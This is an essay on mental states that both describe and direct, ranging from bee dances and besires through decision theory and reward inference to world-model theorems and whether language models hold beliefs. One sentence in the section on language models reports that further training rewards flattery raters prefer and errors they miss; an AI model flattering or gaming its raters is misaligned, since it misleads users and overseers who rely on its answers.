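On her view, these states are more primitive than beliefs and desires, not a combination of the two. An animal that has information about how things are separately from its goals can use either only by combining it with the other, so it must be able to draw practical inferences. Simple animals can manage without that ability.

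A returning honeybee's dance indicates where there is nectar and sends other bees to it. There is evidence that the dance makes each of these bees mark the place on an inner map. Millikan argues that if a bee only ever uses the mark to fly there, the mark still both describes where the nectar is and directs the bee to it. But she also mentions that bees ignore a dance that indicates nectar where they have previously found a large body of water. A bee that does this is comparing the dance with something else it has stored, which is a first step towards using information for more than one purpose.

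This gives a way to tell whether two states have merged or one state has two aspects. If some part of the animal can use the description without the direction, or pursue the goal with different information, there are two states, however regularly they occur together; otherwise there is one. The test doesn't depend on errors, so a hen that never called without food, or a program with a faultless table of moves, would still produce a single state with two aspects.

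In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga argues that this category is much less special than it looks. He claims that if simple representations describe and direct at once, then theories that derive content from proper function imply that *all* representations do. If he is right, such theories can't treat the hen's call as a primitive state from which separate beliefs and desires later developed. But whatever those theories imply about content, the hen's chicks would still differ from the shopper in whether they can use a description for several goals.

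Millikan thinks human intentions also describe and direct. Someone who intends to spend Saturday painting the kitchen needs a representation that will get her to do it. She also needs to represent Saturday as taken, so that she doesn't accept an invitation. Millikan argues that evolving two representations would be wasteful when one could do both jobs. An intention describes and directs the same thing, unlike the hen's call, which describes one thing ("here is food") and directs another ("come and eat").

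That makes intentions vulnerable to an argument in *Against representations with two directions of fit*. Suppose a single list is both a shopping list and a record, and it includes bananas when the basket has none. Its role as a shopping list would require putting bananas in the basket, and its role as a record would require crossing them off the list. If both changes happened, the basket would have bananas but the list wouldn't, and correcting both again would restore the original mismatch. So nothing can have both directions of fit towards the same content.

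The argument shows that an intention can't require both corrections *at the same time*. People make them one after the other, or make only one. If the painter learns on Saturday morning that the shop has no paint, she stops expecting to paint but may still want to. So when an intention fails, the expectation and the aim separate, and by the test above they were always two things, or at least one state that could divide into two. They could still separate even if she always does what she intends and they never actually do.

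### Besires

Moral judgments also seem to act as both beliefs and desires. Suppose a woman judges that she ought to visit her sick aunt, and goes. Her judgment can be mistaken, as beliefs can, and it seems to move her, as desires do. J. E. J. Altham called a state that is both a belief and a desire a "besire". Followers of Hume deny that besires exist. Iain Law explains in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit* that, on their view, whatever a person believes, she will be moved to act only if she also has a separate desire.

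Smith used his definition to argue against besires. If a single state were both a belief that *p* and a desire that *p*, it would have to tend both to lapse and to persist when the person perceived that *p* was not the case. Huw Price replied that this rules out only a besire with one content. The niece's tendencies do not conflict, because she believes that *visiting is right* but desires *to visit*. If she learned that her aunt wanted to be left alone, she would stop thinking that a visit was right. If she only noticed that she had not gone yet, her state would persist and lead her to visit.

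Price's reply shows that besires are possible, but not that anyone has them. The usual evidence against them comes from cases where motivation fails. In a bad winter the niece may be so tired and low that she still thinks she ought to go, but feels no inclination to. A Humean concludes that she had both a belief and a desire, and has lost the desire. A defender of besires can answer that she has lost her old judgment too, and now has a weaker one that doesn't move her.

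The conduct of a niece who always sees what she ought to do and always does it supports neither side. The dispute depends on whether she would keep her judgment if she lost her motivation, and people who disagree about the tired niece will disagree about this too. David Lewis tried to settle the dispute by calculation instead.

### Lewis's argument against equating desire with belief

Lewis's target was the idea that a rational person desires something exactly as much as she believes it to be good. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, quote him as saying that this could equally be put in terms of states "being at once beliefs and desires". Let P(A) be a person's credence that A is the case, and let V(A) be how strongly she desires A, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let A° be the proposition that A would be good. The idea is then that, for every A,

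V(A) = P(A°).

If she is 60% confident that buying a certain house would be good for her friend Ana, she desires to the same degree that Ana buy it.

Lewis adds the assumption that learning that A is the case doesn't change how much a person desires A. This is plausible, because V(A) measures how good things would be *if* A were the case, and finding out that A is the case doesn't alter that. As Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, set it out, the argument then goes as follows:

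1. After she learns A, her credence in A° is P(A°|A), her earlier credence in A° given A.
2. The equation still has to hold, so her desire for A is now P(A°|A).
3. Her desire for A has not changed, so it is still P(A°).
4. So P(A°|A) = P(A°), which means that A is no evidence about whether A would be good, or against it.

Line 4 may hold for someone at a particular moment, but new evidence can make it false. Suppose she is 50% confident that Ana will buy the house and, as line 4 requires, treats this as independent of whether buying it is good. An adviser she trusts completely then tells her, "It won't turn out both that Ana buys it and that buying it is good." She rules out that possibility and rescales the probabilities of the others so that they add up to 1.

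| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ana buys it, and that is good | 0.3 | 0 |
| Ana buys it, and that is not good | 0.2 | 2/7 |
| Ana doesn't buy it, but it would be good if she did | 0.3 | 3/7 |
| Ana doesn't buy it, and it wouldn't be good if she did | 0.2 | 2/7 |

Her credence that it would be good for Ana to buy the house is now 3/7, so by the equation she desires it to degree 3/7. If she then learns that Ana has bought it, her credence that this is good falls to 0, and by the equation so does her desire. But by Lewis's assumption, her desire should stay at 3/7. The equation and the assumption therefore contradict each other unless credences are of a very special kind.

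Bradley and List reply that the contradiction arises only when A is evidence about its own goodness, and that in those cases we should give up Lewis's assumption. If Ana's buying the house is a sign that buying it is bad, it's no surprise that someone who hears of the purchase stops being pleased about it. They also show that the equation and the assumption are consistent if facts about what happens are independent of facts about what is good, and the person learns only facts about what happens.

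Their reply shows that the contradiction is less general than Lewis thought, but it is unconvincing about Ana. Once the friend has heard from the adviser, she knows that *if* Ana buys the house, it will be a bad purchase. She should immediately stop wanting Ana to buy it, before any news of a sale. The number given by the equation changed too late, after her desire had already changed. Equating V(A) with P(A°|A), which doesn't change when she learns A, would avoid this. But this conditional credence is not generally her credence in any single proposition, so her desire would no longer be the same state as a belief that A would be good.

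Whichever of them is right, Lewis's argument needs a person who is uncertain and learns something. An all-knowing mind has a credence of 1 in every truth and 0 in every falsehood. If A is true, P(A°|A) and P(A°) are automatically equal, and if A is false, such a mind never learns A, so Lewis's contradiction can't arise. His argument may separate desire from belief in people, but it doesn't do so in an all-knowing mind. Such a mind could satisfy the equation, but its desires would then all have strength 1 or 0, so it couldn't want one good thing more than another.

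### Knowledge that causes what it knows

Anscombe was interested in a state that, in the most ordinary cases, seems to combine belief and desire. A woman writing on a blackboard with her eyes shut knows what she is writing. According to Frey (2016), in *Action, Practical Knowledge, and the Good*, Anscombe held that people know their own intentional actions immediately, not from evidence. She called this practical knowledge and, following Aquinas, described it as "the cause of what it understands". The words are on the board because the writer knows what she is writing, whereas an observer's knowledge depends on the words already being there.

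Anscombe saw a problem with this. If the chalk had failed to mark the board, the writer would have thought exactly what she thinks now. What she knows can then seem not to depend on what happens, so it is hard to see how it could be knowledge of what happens. Many readers conclude that practical knowledge covers less than it appears to, perhaps only what the agent is trying to do. If so, there are two states, an intention and a belief that she is carrying it out, and only the belief is false when the chalk fails. Ozaltun thinks this is a misreading, and that for Anscombe the agent does know what happens.

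On Ozaltun's reading, it is natural to say that the writer with bad chalk has an intention but no practical knowledge, since the words she would have to know about aren't there. Practical knowledge would then be like the direct awareness that Alston attributes to God, which can't exist without the fact it is awareness of. Unlike an intention or a besire, it would exist only when nothing went wrong, so examining failures would be a poor way to find out what it is.

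Knowledge that causes its object offers the best case for a single state with aspects of both belief and desire in a mature mind, and it suits a perfect agent especially well. Aquinas thought that God's knowledge causes things as a craftsman's knowledge causes what he makes. For a creator who made and willed everything, knowing that there is light and willing that there be light might be one state. But most theists also think that God knows about sins that God did not will. If so, God's knowledge covers more than God's will, and we can tell the two apart without supposing that either has failed.

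### Preferences written as predictions

Some neuroscientists have proposed models of the brain that seem to have no place for desire. In active inference, a theory that Karl Friston and others developed, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and works to reduce the difference between the prediction and the input. It can change the prediction, which is perception, or act to make the prediction come true. On this account, someone raises her arm because her brain predicts the sensations of a raised arm, and her muscles then remove the mismatch. The same kind of prediction therefore serves as both the shopper's list and the detective's list.

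Daniel Yon, Cecilia Heyes and Clare Press object in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (2020) that a theory with only predictions leaves out desire, which psychologists need to explain behaviour. The objection has force because a patient in a dentist's chair may confidently predict pain without wanting it, so wanting something can't just be predicting it.

Ryan Smith, Maxwell Ramstead and Alex Kiefer reply in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology* (2022). They accept that the mathematics has no term called "desire", and that models of simple movement may not need one. But models of decisions contain a term that plays the role of desire, which modellers call a prior preference. Such a model gives each possible plan a probability distribution over what the agent would observe if she followed it. The prior preference is a further distribution, over the observations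 she prefers. The agent favours plans whose predicted observations are close to the preferred ones, and plans that will give her useful information.

Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer illustrate this with simulations of an agent that leaves a dark room for different reasons. A simpler version, with made-up numbers and no information to gain, shows how the two kinds of distribution differ. The agent predicts light with probability 0.9 if she leaves and 0.1 if she stays, and her preference distribution assigns light a probability of 0.9. In the model, the distance between a prediction *q* and the preference *p* is the sum of *q* ln(*q*/*p*) over the possible observations. The distance is 0 for leaving and 0.9 ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9), or about 1.76, for staying, so she leaves.

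The prediction for leaving and the preference are now the same pair of numbers, just as the shopper's and the detective's lists had the same words on them. But the model uses them differently even when everything goes as predicted. Each plan has its own prediction, while the preference is the same whichever plan she considers. If she learned that there was a power cut outside, her prediction for leaving would change, but in the simplest models her preference would not. So the reply rebuts the charge that these models have lost desire altogether. Modellers who call both distributions "beliefs" are using the word for anything expressed as a probability.

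This way of telling belief from desire requires looking inside the model. Suppose another agent predicts darkness with probability 0.9 if she leaves and 0.1 if she stays, and her preference distribution gives darkness 0.9. The distances between her predictions and her preferences are the same as before, so she leaves too. Someone who saw only that each agent left the room could not tell which one wanted the light.

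## Recovering beliefs and desires from flawless behaviour

Watching the two agents in the dark room for longer might not show which of them wants the light. Decision theorists have worked out how much an observer still couldn't determine about an agent's beliefs and desires, even knowing every choice she would ever make.

### Two stallholders who always choose alike

On the standard theory of rational choice, an agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. Let p(s) be her probability for a state of the world s, and let u(a, s) be how much she values taking action a in that state. Then the expected utility of a is a sum over the possible states:

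EU(a) = Σ p(s) u(a, s).

The probabilities stand for her beliefs and the utilities for her desires. Each term is a product of the two, so a change in one can cancel a change in the other. Let q be any other probabilities with the same support, which means that q(s) is above zero for exactly the states where p(s) is. Define new utilities by

v(a, s) = p(s) u(a, s) / q(s).

Then q(s) v(a, s) = p(s) u(a, s) in every state, so every action has the same expected utility as before.

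Suppose Ann and Beth run market stalls and must choose their stock before they know the weather. Ann thinks rain is 80% likely and values money equally in any weather. Beth thinks rain is 50% likely, but money is worth four times as much to her on a wet day, perhaps because she then needs a taxi home.

| | Rain | Dry | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's probabilities | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| Ann brings umbrellas | 10 | 2 | 8.4 |
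| Ann brings ice cream | 3 | 12 | 4.8 |
| Beth's probabilities | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Beth brings umbrellas | 16 | 0.8 | 8.4 |
| Beth brings ice cream | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

Both women bring umbrellas, and each is right to, given what she believes and wants. They also act alike after new evidence. Suppose they hear "dry" from a forecaster who says it before 90% of dry days and 10% of wet ones. Ann's probability of rain falls to about 31% and Beth's to 10%, and both switch to ice cream. The forecast multiplies the terms for rain and for dry weather by the same two factors for both women, so they still rank the actions the same way.

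The recipe works only when the agent is uncertain. If Ann were certain of rain, q would also have to give rain a probability of 1, so her beliefs would stay the same. The recipe therefore can't reinterpret the beliefs of an all-knowing mind, but the cruder reinterpretation, on which a stallholder is always wrong about the weather and wants to make a loss, still can.

Even if a stallholder never errs, an observer can't conclude that her probabilities match how often it rains. If it rains on 80% of such mornings, only Ann's probabilities are accurate, but she and Beth make the same choices and take the same money.

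### Savage's constant outcomes

Leonard Savage's solution, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), was to let the value of an outcome depend only on the outcome itself. In his theory, an act assigns an outcome to each state, and a *constant* act assigns the same outcome to every state, such as £10 whatever the weather. *Context-dependent Utilities* explains the relevant postulate, under which a person's preference between two constant acts, given some event, must not depend on the event. Savage proved that if a person's preferences satisfy all his postulates, only one set of probabilities and one utility scale for outcomes (apart from the choice of its zero and unit) fit them.

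Savage's method infers probabilities from bets. Someone who would rather win £10 if it rains than £10 if it stays dry must think rain more likely, provided that £10 is worth the same to her either way. Beth doesn't meet that condition, but she bets exactly as Ann does. On a scale where £10 is worth 10 to Ann in any weather, it is worth 16 to Beth if it rains and 4 if it stays dry. A £10 bet on rain is therefore worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to Ann and 0.5 × 16 = 8 to Beth, and a £10 bet on dry weather is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 to Ann and 0.5 × 4 = 2 to Beth. Savage's method gives both women a probability of 0.8 for rain, although Beth's is 0.5.

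Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane made this objection in 1990. Beth satisfies Savage's postulate because she prefers more money to less in any weather. The postulate would exclude someone who preferred cash to a raincoat only on dry days, but testing for it wouldn't reveal that all of Beth's utilities are larger on wet days.

They illustrated the problem with currencies. In a simplified version, a trader is indifferent between winning a dollar if the exchange rate is 100 yen to the dollar and winning a dollar if it is 200. If a dollar is always worth the same to her, she thinks the two rates are equally likely. But the same prizes can be described as 100 yen at the first rate and 200 yen at the second. If a *yen* is always worth the same to her, she thinks the first rate is twice as likely as the second. We can't tell from her choices which currency to treat as constant.

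Savage's defenders could reasonably say that £10 on a wet day and £10 on a dry day are different outcomes. But then no outcome can occur in every state, so there are no constant acts from which to build the bets.

*Realism and representations in decision theory* argues that two representations can determine the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. Ann and Beth seem to be such a case, since they would give different answers if someone asked them how likely rain was. Their difference therefore seems real, unlike the difference between 20°C and 68°F, which are the same temperature. An observer can't ask such questions of a chess program that only makes moves.

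### Trading probability against desirability

In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Richard Jeffrey does without constant acts. He gives every proposition both a probability P and a desirability V, so "it rains" has a desirability just as "I bring umbrellas" does. The desirability of a proposition is an average over the ways it could come true, weighted by their probabilities. If A and B can't both be true, then

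V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

The mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out how far a person's preferences determine P and V. Set the scale so that a proposition certain to be true has desirability 0. Then the same preferences also fit

P′(A) = P(A)(1 + cV(A)) and V′(A) = V(A)/(1 + cV(A)),

for any number c that keeps 1 + cV(A) above zero for every A. Here is a gardener's view of tomorrow's weather, transformed with c = 0.25:

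| | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.5 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.8 |
| Cloud | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Frost | 0.25 | −2 | 0.125 | −4 |

On the new numbers, the gardener thinks frost is half as likely and dreads it twice as much. Probability times desirability is unchanged in each row, and the ranking stays the same, even for combinations. For instance, "rain or frost" and cloud are equally desirable on both sets of numbers.

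Unlike the exchange between Ann and Beth, this one has limits. The probability of cloud can't change, because cloud is neither better nor worse than the gardener's prospects as a whole. If there were no limit to how good or how bad propositions could be, only c = 0 would work and the probabilities would be unique. James Joyce's remedy starts with two rankings, one of what a person prefers and one of what she finds more likely. But someone who knows only her choices doesn't have the second ranking.

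### Rewards and planners

Computer scientists face the same problem when they try to infer a program's goal from its actions. In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy (a rule for choosing an action in each situation) that collects as much numerical reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers start from the policy and try to find the reward. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published in 2000, characterises all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. A reward qualifies if the program could never gain by departing from the policy for one step and then returning to it. A reward of zero for everything always qualifies, because no action could then gain anything.

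Less trivial rewards can also be impossible to tell apart. Suppose a chess program always forces mate as quickly as possible. It might receive a reward for checkmate that shrinks with every move, or a penalty for every move before checkmate. Both would produce the same play in won positions.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that an observer can learn more about what an agent wants if the agent chooses partly at random, taking better actions more often but not always, than if it never errs. In the usual model of such agents, if one action is better than another by 2 units, the agent takes it about 88% of the time. The observer can therefore infer from the frequencies how *much* better the action is, whereas a perfect agent's choices show only that it is better. Even so, the observer needs to see the agent pursue the same reward with two different degrees of patience, or in sufficiently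 different environments.

These methods all assume that the observer knows how the agent gets from its goal to its actions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes inverse reinforcement learning as inverting a model of the expert's planning algorithm. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens if the observer doesn't know the planner either. They show that no policy splits into a planner and a reward in only one way. At least three accounts fit a perfect chess program:

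- It wants to win and chooses the best moves for that.
- It wants to lose and chooses the worst moves for that.
- It makes these moves whatever it wants.

The second account is almost as simple as the first, differing only by a minus sign in front of the reward and another in the planner, and the third may be the simplest of all. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that simplicity doesn't distinguish the true split from others that would badly mislead anyone trying to give the agent what it wants. They say the observer needs "normative" assumptions that observation alone can't supply.

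Calling the program error-free is an assumption of this kind. It rules out the second account, on which every move is a blunder, but nothing in the moves justifies it. An observer who makes this assumption still has to choose among all the rewards for which the moves are optimal.

### What a regulator has to contain

So far the observer has had to work out beliefs and desires together. If the desires are known, behaviour can reveal much more about beliefs. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem under the often-quoted title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." A regulator keeps some outcome steady by responding to disturbances, as a thermostat does with temperature.

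The theorem proves less than the title of Conant and Ashby's paper suggests. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) point out that it strictly establishes only that there is an optimal regulator whose response is a fixed function of the system's state. Conant and Ashby count that function as a model, but it could assign the same response to every state, in which case the regulator need not represent anything about the system correctly.

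Richens and Everitt prove a stronger result about agents that can cope with changed conditions. They assume that the agent's decision doesn't affect the facts it depends on, as a doctor's diagnosis doesn't affect which disease the patient has. They also assume that the best decision varies with those facts and that the observer knows the agent's utilities. Someone then changes the environment in various ways, alone or in random mixtures, and tells the agent what has changed. The observer records the agent's decision each time.

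An observer can infer what someone believes from the point at which her choice changes. Suppose an inspector has to accept or reject factory parts, and she minds accepting a faulty part exactly as much as rejecting a sound one. The observer tells her that someone has deliberately broken a randomly chosen fraction m of the parts, and asks what she would do for different values of m. She switches from accepting to rejecting when m reaches 0.375, so at that point she must think half the parts are faulty. If x is the fraction she thinks was faulty to begin with, then 0.375 + 0.625x = 0.5, so x = 0.2. The observer can also find out whether she thinks heat causes faults by changing the temperature of the machines and checking whether the switching point shifts.

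For an agent that always decides optimally, Richens and Everitt show that such questions recover the full causal structure and probabilities of everything that affects its utility, except in finely balanced special cases. If the agent's regret, the amount by which its decisions fall short of the best expected utility, is at most δ, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to δ while δ is small, and the recovered model may miss weak causal connections. They also prove the converse, that anyone with an accurate causal model can work out good decisions under all these changes.

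The inspector's case shows why the utilities matter. If she thought rejecting a sound part was one and a half times as bad as accepting a faulty one, she would switch when 60% of the parts were faulty, and the same answer would put x at 0.36. An observer who didn't know her utilities could find them by telling her that someone had broken a fraction m of the parts and repaired all the rest. Her switching point would then depend only on how much she minded each mistake, not on her original belief about faults. This separates belief from desire, but only if she believes the observer.

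### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, change the goal instead of the environment. They recover a model of the world from a policy and a goal. They compare this with planning, which produces a policy from a goal and a model, and with inverse reinforcement learning, which produces a goal from a policy and a model. They use "world model" to mean an estimate of the probability that each action, taken in each state, leads to each other state. People also apply the term to many other things, including video generators and learned simulators (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026).

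The result assumes an environment with finitely many states that the agent can observe fully. The environment's transition probabilities don't change over time, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent takes as input a goal, which is either a sequence of steps, such as going to the kitchen, pressing a switch and coming back, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of up to n steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

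To recover a probability, the observer gives the agent an either-or goal. Suppose a robot can try to open a sticky door, and each try has a probability p = 0.3 of working. The observer tells it to do one of two things:

- Raise its left arm, then try the door ten times and open it *at most* k times.
- Raise its right arm, then try the door ten times and open it *more than* k times.

The robot has to raise an arm to show which result it treats as more likely. The chance of at most two successes is 0.38, and the chance of at most three is 0.65. A perfect robot therefore raises its right arm when k is 2 and its left when k is 3, and the observer estimates p as 3/10.

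At zero regret, the switch comes exactly at the median number of successes, which is always within one of 10p. With ten tries the estimate is therefore off by at most 1/10, and with a thousand tries by at most 1/1000. An imperfect agent may choose the less likely option when the two are close, which blurs the switch. Richens and colleagues prove that in general the estimate p̂ satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

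A goal with a thousand tries has 2,001 steps, so the formula bounds the error for the sticky door at about 0.015 when δ = 0 and about 0.02 when δ = 0.5. The bound is zero if p is 0 or 1, so in a world without chance, even an imperfect agent of this kind reveals every transition.

For goals the agent must reach in its very next step, however, Richens and colleagues show that even perfect performance does not let us bound any transition probability. An agent pursuing such goals needs to know only which action is most likely to work. Its choices may therefore suggest that one action is more likely to succeed than another, but not how likely either is. If all its actions are equally likely to reach each state, any choice is optimal, whether the probability of reaching a given state is 0.01 or 0.99.

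An agent that performs perfectly on a narrow range of goals can therefore reveal less than one that makes many mistakes across a wide range. By the formula, an agent that succeeded only a tenth as often as the best possible agent would still reveal the door's probability to within 0.015, if it kept up that standard for goals involving 10,000 tries.

The experiments reported with the theorem used a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The guarantee didn't apply to the agents tested, because they failed completely at some goals. Yet for goals at a depth setting of 100, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from about 0.16 for the least trained agents to 0.03 for the most trained. These agents already planned with a built-in model, so the experiments test the recovery method, not the claim that capable agents must have a model.

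Richens and colleagues prove that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. They also show that if the agent acts almost optimally according to its own model, the same questions recover that model, whether or not it is true. If an agent were optimal both in the real world and according to its own model, the questions would give the same answers under either standard.

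### Replies from 2026

*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) objects that hardly any agent could meet the theorem's assumption for long goals. It proves that any suboptimal agent whose choices depend only on its present state and goal will fall below any fixed standard on some sufficiently long goal. Small shortfalls compound, so an agent that succeeded at each step 99% as often as the best agent would complete a chain of 500 independent steps less than 1% as often. The clumsy generalist with 10,000 tries is therefore unlikely to exist. The objection doesn't apply to a perfect agent, so the theorem suits error-free processes better than the AI systems it was written for.

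Lu and colleagues suggest testing one transition at a time, with goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition. If the agent passes, its behaviour gives an estimate of the transition's probability with an error of at most 1/(2(n + 1)) when δ is zero. For transitions that fail the test, a wrong model can fit the same behaviour. Their procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it can check whether an agent's model is right but can't discover an unknown probability.

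*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the original theorem to agents that randomize their choices and don't see the whole state. For agents that randomize, δ must be below one half, so that the agent more often picks an option that is clearly more likely to succeed. The paper also reduces the number of goals the agent must handle. Cifuentes notes that the goals in the proof test whether an agent can judge which of two events is more likely, not whether it can move around intelligently. With the sticky door, for example, everything the observer learns comes from which arm the robot raises at the start.

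That makes the recovery less surprising, because an agent that can correctly answer every question of the form "Is this more likely than that?" must have information about probabilities. The theorem is still informative because the questions are posed as goals, so an agent might learn to answer them without anyone trying to teach it probabilities.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that in all these theorems someone tells the agent which task or environment it faces, and recovers the model by varying that input. If agents have to find out the situation for themselves, the information must be in their memory. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) applies a related idea to bets on what will happen after an action. An agent that rarely bets badly on average must have internal states that distinguish between pasts calling for different bets. For example, a weather forecaster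 who bets well on tomorrow must retain something that distinguishes a falling barometer from a rising one. This result concerns what the agent stores, not just what an observer can compute from its policy, so it comes closer to belief.

### Changing the goal

An endgame program with one fixed goal has no input for goals, so none of these theorems applies to it as it stands. But a programmer could change its goal and see how much of its stored information is still useful. Suppose three programs make identical perfect moves in endgames. The first has a table of best moves, and the second has an ordinary tablebase of outcomes and distances to mate. The third stores only the rules of chess and what counts as winning, and searches every possible continuation, with as much time as it needs.

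We can change the goal from winning to losing in two ways. White might try to lose against an opponent who still wants to win, or both players might try to get themselves checkmated.

| What the program stores | White wants to lose, Black wants to win | Both want to be checkmated |
|---|---|---|
| A best move for each position | No entry says which move loses | No entry says which move to make |
| An outcome for each position | Marks of "loss" show where to go | Only the marks for finished games still apply |
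| The rules, with search | Everything except the old goal | Everything except the old goal |

The table of moves fails immediately, but the table of outcomes does better if only White's goal changes. Suppose each side has a king and a rook, and White is now trying to lose. White can leave its rook where Black's king can take it, and the table marks the resulting position as lost. The distances are less useful, because "Black mates in twelve" is calculated on the assumption that White resists.

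When both sides want to be checkmated, the table of outcomes is nearly useless too. Suppose White has a king and queen against a lone king, and the table gives White a win in six. Black's king can't give checkmate, so White can't be checkmated, and the outcome depends on whether Black can force White to give mate. The table doesn't show this, because its marks describe what happens when each side tries to checkmate the other.

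The program that searches needs only a new definition of winning. Its information about which moves are legal and where they lead does not depend on a goal, so the program comes closest to having a world model separate from its desire. The outcome table is an intermediate case because its information can be used for a few related goals.

Someone who knows the rules of chess can turn the table of moves into the table of outcomes by playing both sides of each position according to the table and seeing who wins and how long it takes. The table of moves therefore encodes every outcome, in much the same sense that a general agent's policy encodes a model of its world. But the program that looks up moves has no means of playing out games in this way. If an agent can have beliefs only if it can use the information itself, a proof that its policy encodes a world model isn't enough to show that it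 has beliefs.

The test isn't conclusive either. A programmer could in principle build a much larger table that listed a best move for every combination of position and goal. A program using it would handle each new goal as well as the program that searches, while still only looking up moves. Such a table would be impossibly large for most purposes. Cifuentes notes that the number of goals in the original theorem grows doubly exponentially with their length, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. A physical machine that handles a wide range of unfamiliar goals is therefore very unlikely to be using such a table, but someone would have to look inside it to find out what it does instead.

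## Whether trained AI systems hold beliefs

The makers of an endgame table decide what each entry records, but nobody decides what each of the huge number of adjustable values in a neural network records. Engineers give the network examples and a way of scoring its output, and an algorithm adjusts the values until the scores improve. A large language model, like the one behind ChatGPT, is a neural network trained this way to predict text. It handles too many unfamiliar requests to be working from a stored list of replies, so it is a better candidate for having beliefs than a program that looks up moves. It also produces many false statements, but whether these count as errors depends on the standard used.

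### Three standards of error

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model receives part of a text and gives each possible next word a probability. Its penalty is −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose that 70% of the training sentences beginning "The capital of Australia is" end with "Canberra", which is correct, and 30% end with "Sydney". A model that gives the two words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average penalty of 0.61 on these sentences. A model that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 has an average penalty of 1.39. The second model is much worse by the training objective, although it is more likely to produce the correct word.

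The user's wishes are a third standard for judging an AI system's answer, separate from the training objective and truth. A traveller wants to know the capital, but a teacher writing a multiple-choice quiz may want a plausible wrong answer.

| Output | Fits the training text | True | Serves the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model gives 30% of travellers "Sydney" | Yes | No | No |
| First model gives a quiz writer "Sydney" as a wrong option | Yes | No | Yes |
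| Second model gives 99% of travellers "Canberra" | No | Yes | Yes |

After pretraining, companies usually train a model further on a different objective, such as producing answers that human raters or automatic tests score highly. This objective is closer to truth and to what users want, but it still rewards mistakes that raters don't notice and flattery that they prefer.

### Whether a language model can make a mistake

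Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, claims that language models strictly speaking cannot "make mistakes", because their function is to reproduce the relations between words in their training texts, and those texts are simply as they are. He grants that the models' statements are often false, so he is judging them by the training objective rather than by truth, and "Sydney" can be a perfectly good output by that standard.

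But models make mistakes by that standard too. If a model gave "Sydney" a probability of 0.5 in the example, it would have misjudged the text. Rehak also writes that AI systems output exactly what their architecture and data determine. That is true, but a calculator with a crossed wire also outputs exactly what its wiring determines. Even broken machines always meet this standard, so it can't define a machine's function.

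Rehak may mean that only something that aims at truth can make a mistake about it. He does deny that these systems have the internal states and motives that lying or careless talk would require. But a slow clock shows the wrong time without aiming at anything. If what training selects for gives a model its proper function, then later training on factual questions gives it the function of answering them correctly, and a false answer is a failure to perform that function. This leaves open whether the model takes anything to be true. Rehak may be right that it doesn't, but he needs a different argument to show it.

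### What a perfect predictor would write

A perfect predictor would give every continuation the exact probability it has in the kind of text the predictor learned from. If it generated text by sampling words with those probabilities, it would produce falsehoods as often as people write them in such text. It would also have to continue each text in the manner of its author. When a letter contains three mistakes about geography, a fourth is quite likely, and a predictor that always corrected the author would predict less well. So the falsehoods a perfect predictor produces are not a fault in the predictor.

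If the training text contained no falsehoods, a perfect predictor would produce none. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) accept this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, but point out that matching the text perfectly would take a prohibitive amount of data. They prove that a model that predicts well but imperfectly will generate errors even if everything in its training text is true.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes hallucinations as cases where a model confidently generates an answer that isn't true. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

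### Why good predictors invent facts

The proof compares generating statements with sorting them into valid and invalid ones. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| members. The result is

err ≥ 2 · err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ.

The three quantities that need explaining are:

- err, the probability that a statement the model generates is an error.
- err_IIV, the rate at which the model fails an "Is it valid?" test. Half the test statements come from the distribution behind the training text, and half are errors chosen at random from E. The model accepts a statement as valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|.
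- δ, a measure of bad calibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and the total probability that those statements have in the training distribution.

Since each kind of statement makes up half the test, 2 · err_IIV is the share of errors the model accepts plus the share of valid statements it rejects. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model generates accepted errors at least as often as the first share. The second share differs by at most δ from the probability that the model generates a statement it rejects. Rejected statements are either errors or valid, and the valid ones have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, because each has at most 1/|E|. Adding these up gives the inequality.

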